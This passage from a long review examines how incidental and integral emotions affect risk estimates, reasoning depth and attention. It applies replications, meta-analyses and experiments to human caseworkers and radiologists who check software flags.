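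This carryover could affect how a caseworker reviews benefit claims that software has flagged for fraud. If a claimant failed to report some income, an angry caseworker might be quicker to conclude that the claimant was dishonest and accept the flag, while a sad one might look harder for an explanation in the claimant's circumstances. This is an inference, since participants in these studies judged hypothetical mishaps or a terrorist attack, not benefit claims. Researchers have also linked anger to shallower thinking, which could make an angry caseworker less likely to check the flag.

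### A larger replication

*Fear, anger, and risk* had almost 5,000 citations by 2022, but apparently nobody had published a direct replication. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendić and Feldman, 2025) repeated the original paper's first three studies as a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. One reason for the replication was that some of the original evidence was weak. A few p-values (0.055 and 0.08) were above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Lerner and Keltner had justified them by using one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction.

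The replication surveyed 780 Americans online, asking how fearful, angry and happy they generally were. Participants also rated their chances of 23 life events compared with other people of the same age and gender, and answered a version of the disease problem with a thousand times as many lives at stake. Lu and colleagues did not induce any emotion, and they left out the original fourth study, which did. Their results therefore concern people who are prone to fear or anger, and can't show how a sudden fright affects someone.

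The table gives their regression coefficients for each emotion, with the other two held constant. A positive number means people with more of the emotion were more optimistic or, in the last row, more willing to gamble. The emotions were measured on different scales, so the sizes of the numbers aren't comparable across a row.

| Judgement | Fear | Anger | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about all events | −0.21 | +0.22 | +0.34 |
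| Optimism about positive events | −0.19 | +0.68 | +0.41 |
| Optimism about negative events | −0.22 | −0.20 | +0.28 |
| Optimism about ambiguous events | −0.36 | +0.51 | +0.36 |
| Optimism about unambiguous events | −0.14 | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.33 |
| Willingness to gamble | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.42 | +0.14 |

The framework correctly predicted the results for optimism in general, and for positive and ambiguous events. For gambling, it correctly predicted the effect of anger but not of fear. Lu and colleagues point out that a 2022 meta-analysis by Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers also found an effect of anger on risky choices but none of fear. They add that the COVID-19 pandemic may have changed how people responded to a problem about a deadly disease.

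The result for negative events matters most for reviewers, because their job is to prevent harm. On average, participants thought they were less likely than others to suffer events such as cancer or a car accident, but anger-prone and fear-prone people were both less optimistic about this. Anger went with greater optimism only about events like winning an award or doubling one's income. This conflicts with Lerner and Keltner's first study, in which anger-prone students gave lower estimates of deaths, though those students were estimating national totals rather than their own chances. An angry radiologist might therefore be no more relaxed than a calm one about a possible bleed.

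The support from ambiguous events is also weaker than it looks. Lu and colleagues asked their own participants how certain and controllable each event seemed, then re-sorted the events by those ratings. The results were similar, but six of the seven events that now counted as ambiguous were positive. Anger might have mattered more for these events because they were positive, not because they were ambiguous.

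Anger was also associated with optimism only after statistical adjustment for the other emotions. Without that adjustment, anger-prone people were slightly less optimistic than others (a correlation of −0.15), because they also tended to be more fearful and less happy. The framework is about the effect of anger alone, but a short-tempered reviewer may well be anxious and unhappy too, so her temper alone is not a reason to expect her to be optimistic.

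Lu and colleagues added hope because it is pleasant but, in Smith and Ellsworth's ratings, low in certainty and control. If those appraisals matter more than valence, hopeful people should have judged ambiguous events much as fearful people did, but they were more optimistic. A peer reviewer, in comments published with Chambers (2024), *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, asked for a fuller discussion of why the framework should fail for hope. Lu and colleagues suggest that hope may be a mixed emotion that is difficult to measure. Their scale may be part of the problem, since it comes from a theory that defines hope as feeling able to plan for and reach one's goals. People who score highly on it probably feel more in control than most, which would make the test unfair.

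### Other explanations

Valence theories can explain the replication's result for negative events, where fear, anger and happiness had the effects expected from how pleasant each emotion is. They do not easily explain why fear and anger had opposite effects for positive events, or why anger and sadness affect blame differently.

Another possibility is that people expect events that match their particular emotion. In *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000) found that the events people consider likely match their specific mood, not just whether that mood is pleasant or unpleasant. A sad person might overestimate the chance of a sad event, and an angry person the chance of an infuriating one. If so, anger could raise or lower an estimate depending on what is being estimated. An angry caseworker might think fraud is more common than they otherwise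 would, without becoming more worried about illness.

The action-priming view is based on what emotions prepare people to do. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), in *Incidentally elicited multiple, discrete emotions have differential effects on risky behavior*, argue that anger prepares people to fight and disgust to get rid of something, and that both narrow attention to a target. Fear prepares people to escape harm and sadness to recover from a loss. They predicted that frightened and sad people would take more risks, because a risky choice offers a way to make up for a threat or a loss. The appraisal-tendency framework predicts the opposite for fear and anger.

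In the first experiment, 236 students looked at pictures that evoked one emotion and then inflated balloons on a screen. Each pump earned points, but the balloon could burst at any time, and the student would then lose the points for that balloon. Across two such experiments, the fear and sadness groups combined took more risks than the anger and disgust groups combined. The difference disappeared when the task was less uncertain.

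This challenges the framework, but the evidence for the alternative has weaknesses. Matsumoto and Wilson did not preregister the experiments, and pooling the groups makes it harder to tell how fear compares with anger. Their prediction also relied on Matsumoto and Wilson (2022), a questionnaire study that had already found the same pattern. From the theory alone, they could just as easily have predicted caution, since someone who is ready to flee might stop pumping early. The tasks also differ in that the disease problem states the odds, while the balloon players had to discover them.

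Constructionist psychologists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett question whether fear and anger have fixed appraisals. They argue that the brain constructs each episode of emotion from more general feelings, such as valence and arousal, and from what the person has learned about emotions. Anger may then involve a strong sense of control in only some episodes. People can be furious with an employer, for example, and still feel helpless. Smith and Ellsworth's participants rated experiences from memory, so their answers may partly reflect what people believe anger is usually like.

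If this is right, anger should make people more optimistic only when they also feel certain or in control. Lerner and Keltner found that people's sense of control helped explain the effect, which is consistent with this. How much control a reviewer feels she has may therefore be a better predictor of how she will judge a risk than whether she is angry.

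## How large and how reliable the effects on risk-taking are

An emotion can bias judgement in a consistent direction but by too little to matter. Researchers estimate the size of an effect using meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies on a common scale. Three meta-analyses of emotion and risk-taking published between 2020 and 2023 had conflicting results for both fear and anger. A later experiment with 7,000 people found no effect of either emotion on risk-taking.

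### Three meta-analyses

Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, combined 136 results from 50 articles, with 9,544 participants. In some studies, experimenters frightened people, for instance with film clips or memories. In others, they measured how anxious people generally were. Participants then chose between gambles or estimated risks. The average correlation between fear and either less risk-taking or higher estimates of risk was r = 0.22.

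The overall figure of 0.22 overstates the effect of a sudden fright because it includes 19 results from people with anxiety disorders, which averaged 0.33. The 52 results from experiments that induced fear averaged 0.15, and the 65 results on ordinary differences in anxiety averaged 0.16. Part of the gap between 0.15 and 0.22 is due to the method of averaging. The 0.22 comes from a statistical model that allows for several results from the same people, while a simple average of all 136 results is about 0.18.

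The results also varied widely, from −0.52 to 0.84. A standard test statistic for this variation was 1,211, when it should have been about 135 if every study had measured the same underlying effect. Wake and colleagues could explain little of this variation. Among studies of risky choice, the average effect was 0.31 when people could win something real, usually money, and 0.14 when they could not. But effects were not larger in studies that frightened people more, which does not fit well with the idea that caution increases steadily with fear.

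Fear had about the same average effect on estimates of risk (0.17) as on risky choices (0.19), but the results for estimates varied less than half as much. This is encouraging for applying the findings to reviewers, because judging the chance of a bleed is more like estimating a risk than choosing a gamble.

The other two meta-analyses covered only experiments on incidental emotions. Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers wrote *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), and Lu and colleagues used its results to interpret their own replication. Matteo Marini's *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) covers decisions about money.

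| Meta-analysis | What it combined | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake and colleagues | 136 results from 50 articles | More caution (0.22 overall, 0.15 when induced) | Only as a comparison for fear |
| *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* | 28 experiments | No effect found | More risk-taking |
| *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* | 114 results from 26 articles | Slightly more caution | No effect on average |

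The last two rows contradict each other on both emotions, although the two meta-analyses addressed nearly the same question a year apart. Conclusions in this field evidently depend on which studies a researcher includes and how they analyse them. For example, an earlier version of Marini's meta-analysis, *20 years of emotions and risky choices in the lab* (2022), combined 109 results from 24 articles and concluded that sadness, like fear, made people more cautious. The 2023 version, with five more results, no longer found an effect of sadness.

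The meta-analyses also disagree about whether financial stakes change how much emotion influences people. Like Wake and colleagues, Marini found that emotion influenced people more when the stakes were real. Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers found that the financial consequences of a choice made no significant difference, though they note that small samples may have hidden one.

### What a correlation of 0.15 looks like

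A correlation of 0.15 is easier to picture as a difference between two groups. The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. For groups of equal size:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of r = 0.15 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations (0.30 / 0.989). If caution follows a bell curve of the same width among frightened people and calm people, the two curves overlap by 88 per cent. About 62 per cent of the frightened people are more cautious than the average calm person, compared with 50 per cent if fear had no effect. If one person is picked at random from each group, the frightened one will be more cautious 58 per cent of the time.

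So even if the estimate is right, knowing that the radiologist has had a fright barely helps us predict how she will read this particular scan. A shift of that size could still matter across many reviews.

### A puzzle about anger

Wake and colleagues found that frightened people differed less from angry people than from people in a neutral state. The average difference was 0.25 in the 44 results that compared fear with a neutral state and 0.13 in the 15 that compared it with anger. The opposite would be expected if fear makes people more cautious than usual and anger makes them less cautious. At face value, the averages mean that anger also made people more cautious, but less so than fear did.

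The gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), so it could be due to chance and the two averages may really be equal. But equal averages would still not fit the appraisal-tendency framework, which predicts a larger average for anger.

The neutral comparisons may also have included different kinds of study. The two sets contain 59 results, but only 52 of the 136 results came from experiments that induced fear, so at least seven of the 59 must have compared groups who already differed in anxiety. Some of these could have been patients, who showed larger effects. If all 19 results from patients were among the neutral comparisons, the other 25 would average about 0.19, and half of the puzzling gap would disappear.

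Another possibility is that the angry groups felt other emotions too. In the national study after 11 September, the anger and sadness groups felt fairly similar emotions, and anger inductions often raise other unpleasant feelings. An angry group that was also frightened would look more like a fearful one. But this would explain the whole puzzle only if the angry participants' fear affected them more than their anger did.

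The simplest explanation is that anger has little effect on risk-taking on average, as Marini found, and that chance and mixed comparisons account for the rest. The comparison is weak in any case, because the studies with an angry group may have differed from the others in many ways.

*Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* (Habib, Cassotti and colleagues, 2015) avoids that problem by comparing fear, anger and control groups. One group of students saw a frightened face before each choice between a certain sum and a gamble, another saw an angry face, and the control group saw no faces. When the choice was described as a gain, the fear group gambled 25 per cent of the time, the control group 36 per cent and the anger group 50 per cent, which is the order that the framework predicts. When the same choice was described as a loss, the groups did not differ significantly. But each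 group had only 20 to 22 students, nobody won any money, and the difference between the fear and control groups was significant only on a one-tailed test.

### The experiment with 7,000 people

*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports a single experiment with 7,000 participants, almost three quarters as many as in all the studies in Wake and colleagues' meta-analysis combined. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform, and followed a detailed analysis plan they had written in advance. The experiment was a conceptual replication, meaning it tested the same idea as earlier work without copying any one study.

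Participants in five groups watched a film clip and then made risky choices that affected their pay. The clips were meant to evoke one of the following:

- calm
- happiness
- fear and anxiety
- sadness
- a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust

Each group had two different clips, which makes a result less likely to reflect a quirk of one film. A control group made the choices without seeing a clip. Another group watched the clips and rated their emotions but made no risky choices. This let the researchers check the clips without prompting the other participants to think about their feelings, which can weaken a carryover effect.

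The clips had large effects on the emotions they targeted but no detectable effect on risk-taking. The groups who saw pleasant clips did not differ significantly from those who saw unpleasant ones, and the emotion groups did not differ from the control group.

Small samples can't explain this result. If the seven groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,000 people, so a comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Such a comparison would almost never miss a true difference of 0.3. The average from Wake and colleagues therefore looks too high, at least for film clips and choices about money.

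The test is less clear for anger because no group felt only anger. Under the framework, anger should increase risk-taking, but sadness and disgust might have counteracted this effect. The result also concerns people's willingness to take risks, whereas a reviewer mostly has to estimate how likely something is. And watching a film clip on a home computer is a much milder experience than almost hitting a lorry.

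Gotsman, Noussair and Qu used more immersive material, inducing emotions with virtual-reality videos before people traded in a laboratory market, and also found no effect on prices. However, events in the market did affect how people felt afterwards. So when a study only observes emotions and financial decisions together, the decisions may have caused the emotions.

Two such studies did find a connection. In *Emotions and Risk Attitudes*, Meier (2022) used a large survey that followed the same people over time and found that their attitudes to risk changed along with their happiness, anger and fear. The relationship was also large around the death of a parent or child. Grief is far stronger than the emotions a film clip evokes, so strong emotions may have effects that those induced in a laboratory lack. But a death in the family can also change a person's income and responsibilities, either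 of which could affect how much risk they want to take.

In two experiments with 329 and 524 participants, Bennett, Fulton and Forbes (2024, *Chasing emotional losses*) repeatedly asked people how they felt during a series of risky choices. People took more risks when they felt worse. Wake and colleagues found the opposite for fear, but Bennett and colleagues measured only how pleasant or unpleasant people felt. Feelings during a run of gambles may also be mostly about the gambles themselves.

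### Realistic emotions, and men and women

Outside the laboratory, people rarely feel one emotion at a time. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer, in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?* (2025), compared a standard fear clip with real news footage. They showed 186 students in Nottingham a scene from *The Shining*, news reports about the BSE crisis (a cattle disease that spread to people in the 1990s) or a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef. Each student then stated, in effect, how much certain money they would value as highly as each of two lottery tickets that paid £12 or nothing, one with a 50 per cent chance of winning and one with an unknown chance.

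The table shows how much less the students valued each ticket than those who had watched the documentary.

| Clip and group | 50 per cent chance | Unknown chance |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shining*, all students | £0.16 less | £0.42 less |
| BSE news, all students | £0.48 less | £0.59 less (significant) |
| *The Shining*, men | £0.49 less | £0.76 less (significant) |
| BSE news, men | £0.91 less (significant) | £1.18 less (significant) |

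Neither clip significantly changed how women valued either ticket. The news footage had the larger effect, although it frightened people less. On a scale from 0 to 8, reported fear rose by 2.2 points after *The Shining* and by 1.0 after the news. The men whose fear rose most were also not the ones who valued the tickets least. In the *Shining* group, the men's lower valuations were instead associated with a loss of pleasant, relaxed feelings. Masters and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, but it shows that an apparent effect of fear could be an effect of feeling less calm.

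*Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* also found a difference between men and women. In three experiments with 106, 64 and 78 participants, some people wrote about something that had made them angry and watched a matching film clip, while others wrote about their evening routine. Everyone then played a balloon game like the one in Matsumoto and Wilson's experiments, but for five cents a pump. When the three experiments were combined, anger had no significant effect overall (d = 0.17). It increased risk-taking in men (d = 0.54, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94), but had no significant effect in women (d = −0.21). Men had not become angrier than women, so they seem to have responded differently to the same feeling.

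The separate experiments are less consistent. The first showed no difference between the sexes. In the second, anger made women more cautious but did not significantly affect men, while in the third it made men bolder but did not significantly affect women. Masters and colleagues had fewer than 30 men per group on average. Researchers who split small samples by sex are likely to find some differences by chance, and the evidence is too limited to predict how a male or female reviewer would respond.

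Angry men also earned more in the balloon game, because most people stop pumping too early and taking more risk increases their earnings. Whether an emotion makes someone's decisions worse depends on what the task rewards, just as a reviewer's best criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Small studies and missing results

The power of a study is its chance of finding a significant result if the effect is real. With a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment with 20 people per group has a power of only about 15 per cent. It would need about 175 per group to reach the usually recommended 80 per cent.

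Low power makes real effects easy to miss and exaggerates the ones that researchers find. With 20 people per group, a difference must be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be significant on an ordinary two-tailed test. If the true difference is 0.3, every significant result in the predicted direction will be more than twice the true size. Habib and colleagues reported differences of 0.64 and 0.67 between the control group and the fear and anger groups. These may be accurate, but a much weaker effect could also have produced them by chance.

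These exaggerations would cancel out if journals also published the disappointing results. But journals publish significant results more readily than others, which is called publication bias. A meta-analysis therefore includes too many studies that found large effects by chance, and adding more such studies doesn't correct the problem.

Soto and Schimmack (2024), in *Credibility of results in emotion science*, measured this bias in two leading journals, *Cognition & Emotion* and *Emotion*. They extracted 65,970 test results and converted each to a z-score, which measures the strength of the evidence against there being no effect. A result is significant if its z-score exceeds 1.96, and their method, z-curve, uses only the significant results. The more power studies have, the further above 1.96 their significant z-scores tend to be. Z-curve can therefore use the distribution of these scores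 to estimate the studies' average power, and so how many non-significant results there should have been.

About 70 per cent of the published results were significant, but z-curve implied that only about 30 per cent should have been, with a plausible range of 14 to 53 per cent. Many of the extracted results concerned side issues, so Soto and Schimmack also looked at the main tests in 241 articles they had coded by hand. They found that 94 per cent of those tests were significant.

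This does not mean that most of the findings are false. An older formula gives the largest share of significant results that could be false positives. With a 30 per cent discovery rate and the usual 5 per cent threshold, it is:

(1/0.30 − 1) × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.12

At most about 12 per cent of the significant results are false positives, although this limit rests on an uncertain estimate and could be as high as about 30 per cent. Z-curve predicts that around 65 per cent of significant findings would replicate with samples of the same size. Soto and Schimmack consider that optimistic and expect roughly half to replicate. They conclude that published studies usually get the direction of an effect right but exaggerate its size, and that meta-analyses of those studies exaggerate it too.

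Wake and colleagues were less worried about their own set of studies. The significant results included many very small p-values, which suggests that at least some of the effects are real. Non-significant results had also been published, since 51 of the 136 pointed in the predicted direction without being significant. They calculated that it would take 10,264 unpublished studies with no effect to make the average non-significant. However, this calculation only addresses whether the average differs from zero, and far fewer missing studies could reduce the average from 0.15 to something negligible. Together with the 7,000-person experiment, this makes 0.15 more believable as an upper estimate for a brief, unrelated fright than as a best guess.

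### When the emotion concerns the risk itself

Most of these experiments deal with incidental emotions. To test whether the results also apply to integral ones, Ferrer and Ellis (2021) combined data from eight experiments on 5,336 people in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*. Participants became afraid or angry about a threat and then judged either that threat, which made the emotion integral, or a different one, which made it incidental.

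Anger lowered people's estimates of unrelated risks, as the appraisal-tendency framework predicts, but raised their estimates of the risk they were angry about. Even when integral and incidental emotions had effects in the same direction, the integral effect was larger. A radiologist who is angry at a lorry driver might therefore worry slightly less about a bleed, while one who is angry that a colleague missed a bleed last week might worry more.

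Emotion may explain only part of the difference. People may also have raised their estimate of a threat because of what they had just learned about it, as with the news report on bioterrorism after 11 September.

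## How emotion changes attention and depth of thought

The experiments on risk measured how much emotion shifted people's estimates, but not how well people told right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer's ability to tell them apart, called sensitivity, depends on how carefully she thinks and what she notices. Psychologists have mostly studied careful thought by testing how people respond to stereotypes and persuasive messages, and attention by using lights, faces and reaction-time tasks.

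### Anger and shortcuts

According to an older view, unpleasant feelings in general make people think less systematically. *All Negative Moods are Not equal* describes this view as widely held for anxiety and sadness, but disputed. In *Negative affect and social perception*, Bodenhausen, Sheppard and Kramer (1994) compared sadness with anger in three experiments.

In the first experiment, participants recalled something that had made them angry or sad, or an ordinary event, and then judged students accused of misconduct. Some of the accused belonged to a group stereotypically associated with the offence. Angry participants relied on the stereotype more than sad ones did, and sad participants did not differ from those in a neutral mood. In the other two experiments, participants read arguments for unpopular positions. The credibility of the person making the argument influenced angry participants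 more than the others.

Stereotypes and credible sources are shortcuts that let someone reach a verdict without working through the evidence. A caseworker who relies on a stereotype about who commits fraud will suspect honest and dishonest members of that group about equally, and so be worse at telling them apart. The damage is greater if the software learned the same stereotype from past decisions, since the caseworker will then tend to agree with the software in the cases where it is wrong. The caseworker can also treat the software as a credible source, especially if it has a good record.

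Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments, but related studies suggest that anger has only a limited effect on prejudice. Kuppens, Pollet and colleagues (2012), in *Emotions in context*, found that anger increased ethnic bias but not gender bias, and only in men. Dang, Ekim and colleagues (2020), in *Is there prejudice from thin air?*, tested a 2004 claim that anger creates automatic bias even between groups invented in the laboratory. They told 99 students in Sweden that they were "figure-oriented", then timed how quickly they paired pleasant and unpleasant words with faces from their own group and another. Angry students showed no automatic bias. But each emotion group had only about 33 people, and an invented group has no stereotype for anger to strengthen, so this result is only indirect evidence against the 1994 finding.

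### Certainty as the explanation

Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton proposed in 2001 that certainty explains why anger and sadness differ. People tend to think about a question until they feel sure enough of the answer. If the certainty in anger or disgust carries over to an unrelated question, people feeling those emotions will feel sure sooner and stop thinking, while the uncertainty in fear should keep people thinking longer.

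To measure how carefully people think, psychologists often give one group strong arguments for a conclusion and another group weak arguments for it. Careful readers agree much more with the strong version, while people who skim agree about equally with both. This difference in agreement roughly corresponds to a reviewer's sensitivity, because it shows how well people tell good reasoning from bad, regardless of how readily they agree in general.

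Tiedens and Linton ran four experiments. In the first, people who felt an emotion associated with certainty were also more certain about unrelated situations. In the next two, people feeling these emotions relied more on the expertise of a message's source and on stereotypes. In the last, they paid less attention to the quality of the arguments. Tiedens and Linton also varied certainty separately from the emotion. This gives better evidence that certainty causes the effects than comparing anger with fear, which differ in many other ways. This work, too, seems to have no published direct replication.

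In an experiment that fits this idea, Greenstein and Franklin (2020), in *Anger increases susceptibility to misinformation*, showed people an event, gave them false details about it and later tested their memory of it. Anger did not affect their memory for true details, but it made them accept more of the false ones. Angry participants were also faster and more confident when they were wrong. A supervisor who took speed and confidence as signs of a good review would misjudge these participants.

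### When angry people check more carefully

Moons and Mackie (2007), in *Thinking Straight While Seeing Red*, found nearly the opposite. In their first experiment, angry participants were better than those in a neutral mood at telling strong arguments from weak ones. In the second, anger had this effect even on people who generally dislike effortful thought. The third helps to explain these results, because angry participants still used a shortcut if it seemed valid and relevant, but otherwise analysed the arguments.

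Another result counts against the idea that anger makes people think lazily. Maia Young and colleagues studied 97 students who believed that hands-free phones make driving safer. They made some of the students angry, then let the students choose what to read on the issue. The Psychologist reports that the angry students were less prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. Anger may make people want to oppose something, in this case their own view.

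These findings may differ because anger involves more than one appraisal. Anger is unpleasant, which can suggest that something is wrong and needs attention, but it also makes people feel confident, which suggests that no more thought is needed. Stavraki, Lamprinakos and colleagues (2020) found in *The influence of emotions on information processing and persuasion* that anger could lead to more or less processing, depending on which appraisal they highlighted. This explanation is plausible, but it makes anger's effect hard to predict outside the laboratory, where nobody highlights either appraisal.

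When an emotion arises may also matter. *Affective and cognitive validation of thoughts* (Briñol, Petty and colleagues, 2018) examines how the confidence that comes with an emotion affects whether people trust thoughts they have already had. By that logic, a caseworker who becomes angry before opening a file might read it less closely, while one who becomes angry after spotting a discrepancy might take the discrepancy more seriously.

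Careful thought can also increase a bias. An anchor is a number that influences a later estimate, even if the number is arbitrary. According to one explanation, people who consider whether the anchor could be right think of evidence that fits it, and this evidence dominates their own estimate, so those who think harder find more of it. Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger (2000), in *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias*, found that anchors influenced sad people more than people in a neutral mood, as this explanation predicts if sadness makes people more thorough. The software's 4 per cent could also act as an anchor, so a sad radiologist might spend longer on the scan and still end up closer to that number. Unlike an arbitrary anchor, the figure is real evidence, so it should influence her to some extent.

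### Narrowed attention

The radiologist can only use what she has noticed, however carefully she thinks. J. A. Easterbrook argued in 1959 that as arousal rises, people use a narrower range of cues. They drop irrelevant cues first, so moderate arousal can improve performance on a simple task. As arousal rises further, they start to drop cues they need. Performance should therefore suffer sooner on a task that depends on many cues than on one that depends on a few.

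In 1971 Gershon Weltman and colleagues put volunteers in a pressure chamber and led them to believe it was simulating a deep dive, although the pressure never changed. The volunteers did a visual task in the centre of their view while watching for a light at the edge. They did the central task as well as people outside the chamber but missed more of the lights.

A region of a scan that the software has marked is probably the centre of a radiologist's attention. Suppose that fear makes her look harder there and less at the rest. In an invented example, 50 of the software's outputs are wrong, 40 with an error inside the marked region and 10 with an error elsewhere. When calm, she catches about 77 per cent of both kinds, or 39 errors. When frightened, she might catch 85 per cent of the errors inside the region and 40 per cent of those elsewhere, or 38 in total. Her overall hit rate would barely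 change, but she would miss six of the ten errors elsewhere instead of two. A study of narrowed attention therefore has to record where the errors were.

Emotion can also affect vision itself. Bruno Bocanegra and René Zeelenberg briefly showed people a fearful or neutral face, then asked them to judge the tilt of a striped patch. After a fearful face, people judged broad stripes more accurately and fine stripes less accurately. A fright might therefore help a radiologist look for a large shadow but make it harder to spot a hairline fracture, though briefly seeing a fearful face is much milder than a real fright, such as a near miss with a lorry.

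### Anxiety, speed and threat

In attentional control theory, published in 2007, Michael Eysenck and colleagues argue that anxiety makes people less able to direct their attention according to their goals and more easily distracted by things around them, especially threats. Worry also takes up working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. A caseworker needs that store to remember a date on one page while looking for it on another.

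The theory separates effectiveness (how good the result is) from efficiency (how much time and effort it takes). Anxious people can often compensate for poor concentration by trying harder, so anxiety should slow them down before it causes mistakes. Nazanin Derakshan and colleagues tested this by asking people to look away from a shape as soon as it appeared. Anxious people took longer to look away correctly, but they did not make more errors. Anxious reviewers with plenty of time might therefore lose no accuracy. Under a strict time limit, they could no longer compensate, so they would lose sensitivity instead of speed.

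The link between anxiety and poorer working memory is fairly well established. In 2016, Tim Moran combined results from 177 samples, totalling about 22,000 people, and found that more anxious people did worse on memory tasks by about a third of a standard deviation. This evidence mostly compares more anxious people with less anxious people, so it does not show that a sudden fright has the same effect.

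In a 1995 experiment by Angela Byrne and Michael Eysenck, anxiety helped people who were looking for a threatening face and hindered them when threatening faces were a distraction. Participants searched for one face in a crowd. Anxious people were faster than others at finding an angry face among neutral ones, but not at finding a happy one, and they were slower to find a happy face in an angry crowd. In 2007, Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues combined 172 studies of attention to threat and found that threats drew anxious people's attention more than other people's, by a moderate 0.45 standard deviations. Most of these studies measured reaction times of well under a second, and a reviewer who finds something a fraction of a second sooner does not necessarily find more.

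A radiologist who checks software's readings of scans does both kinds of search. If the software has wrongly cleared a patient, she has to look for something threatening, such as a bright patch. If it has wrongly reported a bleed, she has to find signs that the patch is harmless, perhaps calcium or a flaw in the image, while the patch keeps drawing her attention. Anxiety could therefore help her catch the software's misses but make it harder to catch its false alarms.

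Brief anxiety can also make people more careful. Oliver Robinson and colleagues had participants press a key whenever a common signal appeared and hold back when a rare one did. They made fewer mistaken presses when they were at risk of an electric shock. This is somewhat like approving a long series of correct outputs and having to stop at an occasional wrong one. But a reviewer also has to work out which outputs are wrong, whereas the participants could recognise the rare signal at a glance and needed only to stay alert and restrain a habit.

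### When the text itself is emotional

Sometimes the emotion is in the material a reviewer reads. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested whether emotional wording makes bad arguments harder to recognise. They started with 200 short arguments that each contained one of five fallacies, such as attacking an opponent instead of their claim or generalising from too few cases. Language models then wrote four emotional versions of each argument by adding a vivid image, a personal story or loaded words. Three people read each of the 1,000 original and rewritten arguments and chose the fallacy it contained, or "none".

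Chen and colleagues scored the answers with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of arguments given a label that really belonged to that category, with recall, the share of arguments in the category that received the right label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Someone who labelled every argument a hasty generalisation would have perfect recall for that fallacy but poor precision. Averaged across categories, F1 was 0.563 for the original arguments and about 0.48 for the emotional ones, which is the 14.5 per cent relative drop that Chen and colleagues report. The share of arguments that readers considered fallacious at all fell less, from about 91 to 86 per cent.

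Extra length does not explain the drop, because the drop tended to be smaller for versions with more added words. Changes to the logic might explain some of it. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of rewritten arguments and found that 89 per cent kept the original reasoning. They then dropped the rewriting method that damaged the reasoning most and kept the better models, but some readers may still have seen an argument whose fallacy had changed.

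The experiment also cannot separate sensitivity (d′) from the criterion (c), because every argument was fallacious. In the signal detection formula, a fall in the hit rate from 91 to 86 per cent means d′/2 − c fell by about 0.26. Either a 0.52 drop in readers' d′ or a 0.26 rise in their criterion could account for this on its own.

Readers also reported the emotion they felt most strongly. Their average F1 was 0.283 when they felt fear, 0.337 for sadness, 0.437 for no emotion, 0.501 for anger and 0.528 for enjoyment. The difference from no emotion was significant for fear and narrowly missed the usual threshold for sadness. Fear may have stopped people from seeing the fallacy, or they may have felt fear because they missed it. For example, an argument that some food causes cancer is frightening mainly to someone who has not noticed that it proves nothing. Fear was also the emotion readers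 reported least often, so its score is based on the fewest cases.

### Mood and false news

Studies of false news come closer to measuring sensitivity, because they usually mix true and false items. In 2020 Cameron Martel and colleagues found that people who reported stronger emotions, pleasant or unpleasant, were worse at telling false headlines from real ones. In *Emotions in misinformation studies* (2024), Lühring, Shetty and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Austria. They asked 422 people how they had felt over the past few days, then asked them to rate the accuracy of 12 real and 12 false news items about COVID-19.

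On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated real items 67 on average and false ones 23, a difference of 44 points. None of the planned tests linked this difference to how pleasant, unpleasant or aroused people had felt, or to their anger or anxiety. The difference was about 1.9 points smaller for each extra unit of anxiety, but this effect was not statistically significant and would be small compared with the average difference.

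Martel and colleagues asked how people felt at that moment, which is closer to the radiologist's situation than the Austrian survey's question about the last few days. The survey is therefore evidence against an effect of general mood, but it doesn't show what a sudden fright would do. Martel and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people told to rely on their emotions believed more false headlines than people told to rely on reason. The instruction changed how people approached the task, so the experiment is weak evidence about emotions that arise on their own.

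The false items did make the Austrian participants angry. When they wrote down their first thoughts, 3.7 per cent of their words about false items expressed anger, against 1.1 per cent for real ones. They often used words such as "nonsense" and "fake", which suggests that many were angry because they had recognised the item as false. But people who were especially bad at spotting false news also reacted to it with more anger than those in the middle, and people who believed more myths about COVID-19 were angrier at real news. Participants seem to have become angry when an item contradicted what they already believed, so their anger was a reliable sign of false news only to the extent that those beliefs were accurate. Most of these participants were well educated and few opposed vaccination, so their beliefs about COVID-19 were usually right.

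By contrast, the more anxious a false item made people, the more accurate they tended to rate it. As with the fallacies, the anxiety could have encouraged belief or resulted from it. *The temporal nature of emotions and misinformation*, a later presentation by Lühring, suggests that each influences the other.

### Checking a file against a flag

Suppose software flags a benefit claimant for an undeclared payment of £600. A bank statement on page 3 of the file shows the payment, and a letter on page 11 shows that it came from a friend repaying a loan, which does not count as income. A caseworker who reads both pages will see why the flag is wrong. The participants in these studies did not have files like this to check, so what follows is inference.

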